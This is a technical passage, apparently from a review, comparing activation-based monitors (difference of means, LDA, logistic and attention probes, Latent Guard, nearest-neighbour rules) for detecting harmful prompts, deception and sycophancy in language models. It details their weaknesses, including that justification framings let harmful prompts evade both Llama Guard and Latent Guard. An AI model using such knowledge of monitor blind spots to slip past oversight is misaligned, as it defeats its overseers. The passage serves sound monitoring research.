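Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates. The mean harmful activation is (1, 1) and the mean harmless activation is (−1, −1). In both classes, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 25. The class means differ by the same amount in both coordinates, but the second coordinate is much noisier.

For Gaussian classes, the AUROC of a linear score with weights w is

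AUROC = Φ( w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difference-of-means direction is proportional to (1, 1). Its scores differ by 4 between the class means and have a variance of 1 + 25 = 26 within each class, so the AUROC is Φ(4/√52), or about 0.71. LDA divides each coordinate's difference by its variance, which gives weights proportional to (1, 0.04). The scores now differ by only 2.08, but their variance is 1.04, and the AUROC rises to Φ(2.08/√2.08), or about 0.93.

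With a cutoff of zero, the nearest-class-mean rule flags 65% of harmful prompts and 35% of harmless ones. A cosine rule with the reference vector (1, 1) and the same cutoff makes the same decisions. LDA flags 85% of harmful prompts and 15% of harmless ones.

Correlations between coordinates can matter even more. Suppose one coordinate reflects harm plus prompt length, another reflects only length, and harmful and harmless prompts have the same average length. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so the difference of means gives it no weight. LDA gives it a negative weight, which subtracts the effect of length from the first coordinate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means a pattern, meaning how activations change when the concept changes, and a probe's weights a filter, meaning the combination of coordinates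 from which the concept is easiest to read. A large weight in a trained probe is therefore not evidence that the coordinate represents harm.

### Why the gain can vanish

LDA requires an estimate of Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when activations have 4,096 coordinates. A dataset of 200 examples contains only about 820,000 numbers. After the builder subtracts each example's class mean, the examples vary along at most 198 directions, which leaves at least 3,898 in which the estimated variance is zero. The estimated matrix therefore has no inverse, which the formula for w requires.

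The zeros also allow a probe to separate the training examples perfectly without detecting harmfulness. If the class means differ at all along one of these directions, all the harmful training examples have the same score there, and all the harmless ones share a different score. This would usually happen even if someone had assigned the labels at random. When there are more coordinates than examples, perfect accuracy on the training set is therefore almost no evidence that a probe detects harmfulness.

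A common remedy is to add a constant λ to the variance of every coordinate:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The inverse now exists, and a larger λ makes the estimated covariance matter less. When λ is very large, the weights return to the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example the change looks like this:

| λ | Weights, scaled | Cosine with the difference of means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
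| 0 | (1, 0.04) | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1 | (1, 0.08) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 13 | (1, 0.37) | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 100 | (1, 0.81) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| no limit | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In this example, regularisation does only harm, because the true variances are known. When the covariance is estimated, regularisation protects against variances that are wrongly estimated as zero. If the data are so scarce that only a very large λ works, the trained probe is effectively a difference-of-means rule and loses most of its advantage.

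How often this happens depends on how the noise is spread across directions. Two hundred examples are too few to estimate the whole covariance matrix, but enough to find a few directions with very high variance. Regularised LDA reduces the weight along those directions and leaves the rest of the difference of means mostly intact. This is sufficient if most of the noise lies in those directions.

Sadeghi and Becker found such a case in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied λ for two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review, always with fewer examples than coordinates. Results were best when λ was close to the average variance per coordinate, which is 13 in the table above. With λ near that average, the AUROC on held-out examples was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Neither concept is harmfulness, and the held-out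 examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the gain for a safety monitor could be smaller.

Their measurements also show why a penalty chosen for one model may not suit another. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma. A λ of 10 would be a thousand times the average variance in Llama, which would make the classifier's direction nearly the same as the difference of means. In Gemma, it would be less than 1% of the average variance.

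Standardising removes this difference in scale, which is part of the correction LDA makes. In the two-coordinate example, the variances over both classes together are 2 and 26, because the gap between the class means adds 1 to each. A difference of means in standardised coordinates is therefore equivalent to raw weights of 2/2 and 2/26, or about (1, 0.08), which give an AUROC of 0.92. Standardising requires estimates of only 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million covariance entries, and those estimates don't need labels. However, it cannot correct for correlations, such as the effect of prompt length described above. When a trained probe on standardised activations is compared with a difference of means on raw ones, a gain attributed to training may come from standardising.

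### How far fitted directions turn away from the difference of means

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured the angle between the weights of a logistic regression classifier and the difference of means. They had two models write replies to 50 training scenarios under contrasting system prompts, one set for honesty and one for compassion. They then averaged the activations over each reply and fitted the classifier with C = 1 at every layer.

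| Model and trait | Mean cosine over layers | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | 0.99 | 8° |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | 0.98 | 11° |
| Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | 0.94 | 20° |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 0.80 | 37° |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to overlap between honest and dishonest replies, which were harder to separate in Qwen. The formula for w supports this explanation. When the classes are far apart and the examples have similar margins, all the examples have similar influence, so their weighted sum is close to the difference of means. When the classes overlap, examples near the boundary or on the wrong side have much more influence than the others, which turns w away from the difference of means.

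Sadeghi and Becker report much larger angles. In their experiments, the directions that used the covariance most had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. They used regularised LDA, and their classes overlapped more along the difference of means, so the results are compatible.

Two directions with a high cosine similarity can still differ in how well they detect. In the two-coordinate example, the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.71, but a direction with a cosine of 0.94 to it can have an AUROC of 0.79, because turning slightly away from a very noisy coordinate removes a lot of variance. Only a test on held-out examples can show whether the turn improves detection.

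Fitted weights also depend more on the particular sample than a difference of means does. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits a dataset in half by topic, computes a direction from each half and measures the cosine between the two. For English texts in one model, the average cosine was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression when activations came from the last token, and 0.724 and 0.182 when they were averaged over tokens. The regularisation was fixed, and a stronger penalty would probably have brought the logistic directions closer together. Unstable weights make it risky to interpret any single weight, but they do not necessarily make a bad detector, because in thousands of dimensions many different directions can separate the same two classes.

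### Learned attention pooling

So far each text has had a single activation vector, from one token or from an average over tokens. An attention probe learns the average as well. In the form that *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* gives, it has two vectors, a query q that decides how much each token counts and a value vector v that measures the evidence at each token:

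score = Σ α_t (v · x_t), where α_t = e^(q · x_t) / Σ e^(q · x_s)

The weights α_t are positive and add up to 1. Suppose one token in a ten-token prompt has an evidence score v · x of 2 and the other nine have 0. A plain mean gives the prompt a score of 0.2. If q · x is 3 for the token that scores 2 and 0 for the rest, that token has a weight of 0.69 and the prompt scores 1.38.

In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, replies followed a template, and usually only the last word showed whether the model had agreed with the user. In one example, the attention probe put a weight of 0.38 on the repeated answer, whereas a plain mean over a twelve-token reply would give every token 0.08.

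The attention probe has only about twice as many parameters as a linear probe, but it is harder to fit. Logistic regression and the SVM are convex problems, so a correct solver reaches the same minimum from any starting point. The attention probe's objective is not convex, because changing q changes which tokens v has to fit, so the result can depend on the random starting values. Bajwa and Poesio trained three copies from different starting values and averaged their scores.

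The query also needs enough positive examples to learn from. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes whose inputs are distances to a set of reference activations. Attention pooling was consistently worse than mean pooling when the classes were unbalanced, and the paper suggests that rare positives give the probe little training signal for finding the relevant tokens. Balancing the classes helped on short texts, but attention pooling remained substantially worse on longer ones. On ordinary activations from a single model, the two methods performed about equally well.

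In other tasks the choice of tokens makes a large difference. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer that DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it replies, would give to a multiple-choice question. An attention probe was right 88% of the time at its best layer and a linear probe 32%. When trained on random labels as a control, the attention probe reached 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This makes it unlikely that leaked test answers produced the result, but it is a weak test of overfitting, because even a probe that memorises its training examples cannot predict random labels on new ones. Accuracy on the randomly labelled training examples would better measure how much the probe can memorise.

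*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes covariance pooling, which records how pairs of activation coordinates vary together across a text. Without some restriction, a probe on these features would need a weight for every pair, which means millions of weights for a typical model.

### Probes with curved boundaries

A linear probe cannot represent every rule. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when a reply agrees with the user and −1 when it disagrees, and another is +1 when the user is right and −1 when the user is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the reply is true when the two coordinates match. True replies are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two classes, and the difference of their means is zero because both means are (0, 0). The product of the coordinates does separate them, since it is +1 for true replies and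 −1 for false ones. In practice, the language model may already have computed something like this product and stored it along a separate direction, in which case a linear probe is enough.

Oldfield and colleagues add products explicitly. They fit a linear probe, freeze it, and then add terms of increasing degree. The second-degree version is

score = b + w · x + Σ c_r (u_r · x)²

where the sum runs over 64 learned directions u_r with coefficients c_r. Squaring u_r · x produces products of every pair of coordinates, and limiting the number of directions avoids a separate weight for each pair. Because the linear part stays fixed, a monitor can stop after it when the answer is already clear and compute the other terms only for uncertain prompts.

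They compared this method with a linear probe and with small neural networks, which pass the activation through several layers of weights with a nonlinear function between them. All the probes detected harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a large public collection. Going from the linear probe to a fifth-degree polynomial raised the F1 score on the test set by 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100 in the four models. In one model, Qwen3-30B, a neural network scored 1.8 points higher than the linear probe on the validation set but 0.05 points lower on the test set. The validation examples came from the same pool as the training examples, and what the network had learned about that pool did not all apply to the test set. Oldfield and colleagues expect smaller datasets to require stronger regularisation to prevent overfitting.

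Adding layers can quickly increase the number of parameters. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. They report 12.6 million parameters, but the layer sizes they list add up to about 13.9 million, some 3,400 times as many as a linear probe has. One of their datasets had about 100,000 examples, and they used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. They did not test a linear probe on the same activations, so it is unclear whether the extra layers helped. They conclude that safety information in the model is linearly separable, which would be a reason to try the simpler probe.

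A nearest-neighbour probe has a curved boundary without fitting any weights. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) stores the activations of labelled training prompts and finds those with the highest cosine similarity to a new prompt's activations. The score is the share of these neighbours that are malicious, averaged over a range of layers. The method combines cosine similarity with direct use of the labels, and it can represent several separate clusters of harmful prompts, which a single class mean would blend together. The amount of computation grows with the training set. An exact search compares each new prompt with all of the roughly 65,000 stored examples at every layer in the range, whereas a linear probe needs one dot product.

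## Comparisons on the same data

Few studies have run a cosine rule and a trained probe on the same activations with the same labels. In the largest such comparison, Mishra and colleagues tested 38 monitors on 15 open models from four developers. Smaller studies cover deception, sycophancy, robot control and logical arguments. These comparisons help separate the effect of fitting weights from the effects of other design choices.

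### The reworded prompts

The 38 monitors are 19 combinations of method and training set, each applied at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template. The methods include a linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, and Latent Guard. The linear probe is a logistic regression on the standardised activations of one layer, with the layer and penalty chosen by cross-validation.

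One training set follows Latent Guard's published recipe of 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. Three other sets, which Mishra and colleagues call curated, have 100, 500 and 2,000 examples per class. Their labels come from the source datasets and don't depend on whether the model refused or answered the request. These sets also include harmful requests with no obvious warning signs and harmless requests that sound harmful.

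On held-out prompts from the same sources, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so this test could not rank them. The main test therefore uses 2,248 requests with wording that points to the wrong class. Of the 1,712 harmful requests, 662 have surface changes such as slang or misspellings, 750 include a respectable-sounding justification, and 300 are set in a jailbreak-style scenario. Of the 536 harmless requests, 300 are set in the same kind of scenario. The other 236 are ordinary instructions in which a language model replaced a word or two with violent or criminal terms, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

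Mishra and colleagues also trained text-only baselines on the same examples. One is a logistic regression on word counts, with more weight on rare words and phrases. The others use sentence embeddings, which are vectors a separate model computes from a text.

The last baseline is the model's own refusals, identified by searching its responses for standard refusal phrases. The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful reworded prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as that model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. The results below are medians over the 15 models unless stated otherwise.

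### At the last instruction token

With 2,000 training examples per class, the monitors that read the last instruction token compare with the baselines as follows:

| Monitor | Input | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Latent Guard, standardised, later layers only | activations | 0.70 | 30.1% |
| Linear probe | activations | 0.809 | 31.5% |
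| Neural-network probe | activations | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | text | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Neural network on embeddings | text | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, without further training | text | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32.1% |

The linear probe ranks the prompts much better than Latent Guard. Latent Guard's AUROC rises only from 0.63 with 100 labeled examples per class to 0.65 with 2,000. On the reworded prompts, Llama Guard 3 beat the published version of Latent Guard in every model, by 0.186 in AUROC, although Zhao and colleagues had reported that Latent Guard performed about as well or better.

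The probe's advantage is smaller when measured by the share of harmful prompts caught. The probe caught 26.1% with 100 examples per class, 36.6% with 500 and 31.5% with 2,000, so more labeled examples did not steadily improve it at this threshold. It also did no better than the model's own refusals.

Learning the weights accounts for less than half of the probe's lead over Latent Guard in AUROC. Mishra and colleagues separated the causes by fitting logistic regressions with a penalty that pulled the weights towards the difference-of-means direction instead of towards zero. With a very strong penalty, the weights stay at the difference of means, but the monitor still computes its score as a probe does, from a dot product at one layer. This version had an AUROC of 0.741. Weakening the penalty so that the data determined the weights raised the AUROC to 0.806. About 0.09 of the lead therefore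 came from changing how the monitor computes its score, and about 0.065 came from learning the weights.

The number of labels matters mainly for the second part. With 100 curated examples per class, the probe's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the difference of means, as expected when there are too few examples to estimate the covariance. With 2,000, the similarity was 0.32. Replacing Latent Guard with a linear probe trained on 100 labels per class therefore mostly changes the layer and the scoring formula.

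Standardising also helped the cosine rule more than adding labels did. With 100 examples per class, the standardised version of Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.628 for the original, while using twenty times as many labels raised the original's AUROC by only about 0.02. Part of the gain from standardising may come from removing the shared component that distorts cosine similarities. But the standardised version also leaves out the first quarter of the layers, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

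#### The cutoff at zero

Latent Guard's published cutoff performed close to chance on the two sets of jailbreak-style prompts. Mishra and colleagues added the share of harmful prompts the rule missed to the share of harmless prompts it flagged. A monitor that flags prompts at random has a sum of 1, however often it flags. Latent Guard's sum was between 0.78 and 0.96 in all 15 models, while Llama Guard 3's was 0.50 on the same prompts.

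| Model read by Latent Guard | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 3% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 36% | 0.94 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 33% | 45% | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11% | 79% | 0.90 |

With the same formula, recipe and cutoff, the monitor rarely raised an alarm in one model and flagged almost everything in another. Moving the cutoff would mostly replace missed detections with false alarms, or the reverse, because the scores of the two classes overlap heavily.

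#### What activations add to the text

The embedding classifiers are a stronger baseline for the linear probe than Latent Guard is. With 500 examples per class, the best activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.77, and logistic regression on embeddings had 0.80. With 2,000 per class, the probe led by 0.015, but the lead was statistically clear in only 3 of the 15 models. The probe and the embedding classifier use the same fitting method, and access to the model's internals added little overall.

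On harmful requests with a justification attached, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings, and the difference was clear in all 15 models. The justification lowered the AUROC of Latent Guard and the embedding classifiers but did not affect the probe with 2,000 examples per class.

The linear probe also appeared to have an advantage when Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only the harmless prompts with violent words. It caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusal did, compared with a gain of only 3 points for the neural network on embeddings. The probe had evidently learned to give little weight to alarming words, perhaps because its harmless training examples included many such prompts. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, of which the typical model refuses about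 4%.

None of these monitors came close to detecting harmful prompts as well as is possible from the text. Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe, takes a prompt and a written definition of harm as input. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts. Mishra and colleagues use it only as an upper reference because it requires a paid call for each prompt and TypeSafe has not published its size or training data.

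### At the last template token

With the same formula and the same 200 training examples, Latent Guard's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.779 at the last template token, and it caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts instead of 22.5%. Labels also affected the two methods differently. The table gives the gain over the model's refusal, which is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught minus the share that the model refused.

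| Training examples per class | Latent Guard, instruction token | Linear probe, instruction token | Latent Guard, template token | Linear probe, template token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, published recipe | −0.102 | −0.056 | +0.074 | +0.074 |
| 100, curated | −0.099 | −0.054 | +0.079 | +0.082 |
| 500, curated | −0.105 | +0.006 | +0.084 | +0.032 |
| 2,000, curated | −0.092 | −0.020 | +0.074 | −0.025 |

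These figures are medians of the individual models' gains, so they can differ from the gap between the median shares. At the template token, Latent Guard with the published recipe was clearly better than the refusal in 12 of the 15 models and clearly worse in none. The linear probe was equally good with few labels but lost its gain as the number of labels grew. With 2,000 examples per class, it was clearly worse than the refusal in 7 models and better in 1.

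According to Mishra and colleagues, correct labels can make a harm detector worse because the good monitors at this position detect the model's decision to refuse. Each additional harm label that disagrees with that decision pulls the probe away from the signal that made it successful.

#### Testing whether a score follows the decision

Harm and refusal usually occur together, so a high AUROC for harm cannot show which one a monitor detects. Mishra and colleagues used prompts on which two models, A and B, behaved differently. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which the monitor on model A separates the prompts that A refused from those that A answered, using only prompts on which the two models disagreed. Let π_BA be the same quantity for the monitor on B. The disagreement statistic is

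Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

On these prompts, A refuses exactly when B answers. If the two monitors always agreed on a prompt's score, scores that ranked A's refusals high would rank B's low, so π_BA would equal 1 − π_AB and Π would be zero. A positive Π means the scores follow each model's own decisions. As a reference point, Mishra and colleagues scored prompts by the probability that a model's reply begins with a typical refusal word, which gave a Π of 0.49.

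Latent Guard's Π on the reworded prompts was 0.05 at the instruction token and 0.42 at the template token. The effect was also larger at the template token in a regression on a separate set of 1,048 prompts. After controlling for the harm label and for how many other models refused the prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in Latent Guard's score multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.15 at the instruction token and by about 4.9 at the template token.

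Π also separates the successful monitors from the rest. All monitors with a Π of at least 0.25 had a median gain over the refusal of 0.04 to 0.10, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 0.03. No monitor had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The probability of a refusal word had the highest Π but caught slightly fewer harmful prompts than the refusal did, so a high Π alone is not enough to make a monitor successful.

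Latent Guard at the template token resembles a known method of detecting refusal. Arditi and colleagues took the average activation just before the reply for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They found that removing the resulting direction from the model's activations stops it from refusing. When Mishra and colleagues used a similar direction as a monitor, it caught almost exactly as many harmful prompts as Latent Guard did. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) notes that its harmful-intent direction uses the same arithmetic as this refusal direction. However, the harmful-intent direction uses the maximum over the tokens of the plain text, while the refusal direction uses the last token of the prompt in chat format.

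#### Why labels change the probe and not the mean

On held-out prompts from the curated sources, the typical model refused 94% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. If the training sets have the same rates, a set with 100 examples per class contains about 7 prompts where the model's decision doesn't match the label, and a set with 2,000 per class contains about 140.

These exceptions have little effect on a difference of means, because they make up the same small share of each class whatever the size of the training set. They can have a large effect on logistic regression, because examples on the wrong side of the boundary influence its weights most. A probe that follows the refusal decision gets all 140 exceptions wrong, and correcting them requires different weights. The measurements are consistent with this mechanism. At the template token, the cosine between the probe's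 weights and the difference of means fell from 0.937 with 100 curated examples per class to 0.21 with 2,000, and the probe's Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. With 2,000 examples per class, the probe caught about the same share of harmful prompts at both positions, 30.1% at the template token and 31.5% at the instruction token.

Mishra and colleagues trained a probe with the strongest regularisation penalty among those that had tied in cross-validation, and its weights were almost identical to the difference of means. With 100 curated examples per class, this probe had a gain of 0.104 at the template token, the largest of all 38 monitors.

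However, at a single template-token layer, the AUROC of the difference-of-means direction fell from 0.811 to 0.736 as the curated data increased. Class means are therefore at least somewhat sensitive to the choice of examples, and averaging over all layers may partly explain why Latent Guard stayed stable.

#### What the gain is worth

The gain over the refusal must come from harmful prompts that the phrase search counted as answered. Latent Guard at the template token flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the typical model refused, and 18% of those counted as answered. In an audit of 135 replies that the search had counted as answers, from three models, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in words that the search had missed.

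The audit covered answered prompts in general, not just those that Latent Guard flagged. Mishra and colleagues read the beginnings of 12 flagged replies and found three or four that complied fully. Latent Guard therefore catches some failures, but how many is unknown.

The two positions gave different results on a harmless prompt asking for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the prompt, but Latent Guard wrongly flagged it at the instruction token only, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused the prompt, and Latent Guard made the same mistake by flagging it at the template token only.

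A class-mean rule at the template token can give an operator an early estimate of whether the model will refuse. It is a poor independent safeguard, because a framing that gets the model to comply also lowers the rule's score. For each of three models that Mishra and colleagues examined, between 366 and 568 of the harmful prompts with a justification got an answer and were missed by both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard at both positions.

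The study's threshold depends on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, so small differences in the share caught are unreliable. The phrase search misses some refusals, so better labels would raise the refusal's own hit rate and make every monitor's gain smaller. The harm labels come from the source datasets. Models generated and checked the 236 prompts with violent words, and no one manually reviewed all of them. The study uses one data split and models with at most 32 billion parameters. It also leaves out probes that average over tokens or use learned attention, so combining the activations of the whole prompt might give better results.

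### Fitted weights against a plain projection

Latent Guard and the linear probe differ in several ways, but Bajwa and Poesio ran a closer comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each text by the dot product of its activation with either the difference-of-means direction or the weights of a logistic regression, using the same layer, tokens and labels. Neither score divides by the activation's length, so cosine normalisation cannot explain the difference between them. The two methods also differ in preprocessing, because they standardised the activations only for logistic regression.

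The test texts were deliberately different from the training texts. For deception, the probes were trained on true facts under honest or deceptive system prompts. They were tested on 54 examples in which identical answers were honest or deceptive depending on the context, and on 742 in which a character with a motive to lie either lied or did not. For high-stakes situations, the training data was single synthetic prompts and the test data was 2,984 real conversations. For sycophancy, the topic changed from subjects such as geography to arithmetic, while the format stayed the same.

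| AUROC on shifted data | Difference of means, mean over tokens | Logistic regression, mean over tokens | Difference of means, last token | Logistic regression, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, both test sets | 0.679 | **0.722** | 0.696 | 0.571 |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.737 | **0.774** | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Sycophancy | 0.802 | 0.825 | **0.879** | 0.847 |

Logistic regression performs best on deception and high-stakes conversations, and the difference of means performs best on sycophancy. A probe with learned attention does not perform best on any of the three, with AUROCs of 0.685, 0.755 and 0.861. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the reversal may come from the data, because averaging over a templated reply dilutes the evidence in its last word.

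The table supports a more specific version of this explanation. With mean pooling, logistic regression does better than the difference of means in all three tests, including sycophancy. With the last token, the difference of means does better for deception and sycophancy, and the two methods are level for high-stakes conversations. So the better method depends at least as much on the pooling as on the behaviour. A single token's activation contains a lot of information about that word, and fitted weights may depend on patterns in it that do not carry over to new texts. Averaging over many tokens would reduce this risk.

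The deception results for the last token fit this explanation. On held-out examples similar to the training data, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.996 and the difference of means had 0.948. On the shifted data, the difference of means scored 0.125 higher than logistic regression.

Even the method that ranks examples better can miss most positive examples at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar high-stakes examples, logistic regression with mean pooling caught 86.2% of the positive examples and the difference of means caught 39.8%. On the real conversations, they caught 5.1% and 2.3%.

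There are also reasons to treat the exact order with caution. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by how well the difference of means performed, which slightly favours that method. They did not check whether the sycophancy scores merely reflect agreement with the user. The user was right in 29% of the honest training examples, so agreement alone could not completely separate the classes, but it could still account for part of the AUROC. All the results come from one model.

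Two earlier comparisons suggest that the advantage of fitted weights can depend on the size of the model and on which negative examples the test includes. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that the difference of means classified true and false statements less accurately than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but about equally well in the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared several deception probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from texts unrelated to deception, but the methods were relatively close at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

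### Predicting a robot's failure

The largest advantage for a trained probe was in a robotics study. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, monitored OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, they covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. The monitors had to identify the steps shortly before a failure. The activations came from inside a layer rather than from the residual stream.

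| AUROC | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Covered image, layer 8 | 0.666 | 0.952 |
| Covered image, layer 10 | 0.585 | 0.801 |
| Covered image, layer 16 | 0.654 | 0.972 |
| Shifted image, layer 16, failed episodes only | 0.635 | 0.689 |
| Shifted image, layer 16, all episodes | 0.731 | 0.725 |

Much of the gap on the covered images may come from the labels. Mahato and Ren built the difference of means from the average activations of whole episodes, labeled only by whether the robot succeeded or failed. They trained logistic regression on individual steps, with labels that marked the last 20 steps before a failure. Logistic regression was therefore the only one of the two trained on almost exactly what the test measured.

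The training and test episodes also shared tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have been detecting situations from its training data. When Mahato and Ren moved the camera image instead of covering it, the probe's lead fell from 0.318 to 0.054. The lead disappeared when they added the successful episodes to the test, a change that favours the difference of means, which they had built to separate success from failure.

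### CAST against its nearest neighbours

A cosine rule can also make better use of its labels without fitting any weights. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, compared CAST with a nearest-neighbour version called K-CAST. The models had to judge whether an argument was logically valid, even when its conclusion sounded false. Steering in one direction helped them with valid arguments and the opposite direction helped with invalid ones, so a check had to choose the direction.

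Their version of CAST computes one condition vector from valid arguments and one from invalid arguments, and picks the class with the higher similarity score. K-CAST instead finds the training activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new argument and takes a majority vote among them, much as SALLIE does. Both methods used the same 2,400 training examples.

| Accuracy after steering | No steering | CAST | K-CAST |
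|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79% | 81.04% | 92.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.29% | 85.86% | 85.28% |

In Llama, replacing the summary vectors with individual examples raised the accuracy of the steered model's answers by more than 11 percentage points. Valentino and colleagues attribute the gain to information that CAST loses when it combines many activations into one vector. This is plausible for logical validity, since the valid arguments follow many different schemes and may form several clusters. But K-CAST had no advantage in Qwen. Answer accuracy also depends on both the check and the effect of steering, and the study did not test a linear probe as the check, so the results don't show whether a trained classifier with one weight per coordinate would have achieved the same gain.

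*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also makes it hard to separate detection from steering. It compares CAST's on-or-off check with a method that varies the strength of steering to make text less toxic. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, CAST often did not activate, so toxicity fell very little and the model's other abilities were unaffected. The variable-strength method better balanced reducing toxicity with preserving abilities when the models wrote longer texts. This was measured after steering, so it does not establish that the method's detector ranked prompts more accurately.

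## How many labels are needed, and which ones

A builder uses labels to find a direction, to fit a weight for each coordinate, and to choose a layer and a pooling method. A few dozen examples per class can be enough to find a direction, while fitted weights can keep improving with thousands. The choice of examples may matter more than the number.

### Tens of examples for a direction

The difference-of-means direction improves quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose the true class means are a distance D apart, and T is the variance within each class, summed over all coordinates. With n examples per class, the estimated difference has an expected squared error of 2T/n, so its cosine with the true difference is roughly

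1 / √(1 + 2T / (nD²))

If T is five times D², the cosine is about 0.71 with 10 examples per class, 0.91 with 50, 0.95 with 100 and 0.995 with 1,000. More labels make this direction more precise, but they don't reduce the weight it gives to noisy coordinates.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* measured how detection performance changed between 10 and 100 labelled examples per class in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The difference of means stopped improving at around 50 examples per class. With 100, it had an average AUROC of 0.975 and caught 70.6% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

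### Hundreds or thousands for the weights

The same study fitted a second direction, which starts at the difference of means and moves to maximise

Σ σ(w · (x_i⁺ − x_j⁻))

over all pairs of a harmful activation x_i⁺ and a harmless one x_j⁻, where σ is the logistic function. This is a smooth count of the pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. With 100 examples per class, fitting turned the direction by only 9° on average and raised the AUROC by only 0.007. But the share of harmful prompts caught at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 70.6% to 79.7%. The fitted direction was still improving at 100 examples per class, the largest number tested.

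Larger corrections need more labels. Mishra and colleagues showed this in their comparison when they increased the curated training sets from 100 to 2,000 examples per class.

Unlabelled text could in principle replace some of these labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained on ordinary text, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. If one feature already corresponds to harm, a probe needs few labels to find it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. It compared picking the best of five ordinary probing methods on validation data with picking from those five plus autoencoder probes. Adding the autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement on average at any training-set size. When data was plentiful,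 the best ordinary method was most often logistic regression.

### Asking the model instead

A builder with no labels can ask the model whether a text has the property being monitored. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o questions such as whether a passage contained harassment, and took the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". They compared this method with probes on four tasks: harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and sentiment in film reviews.

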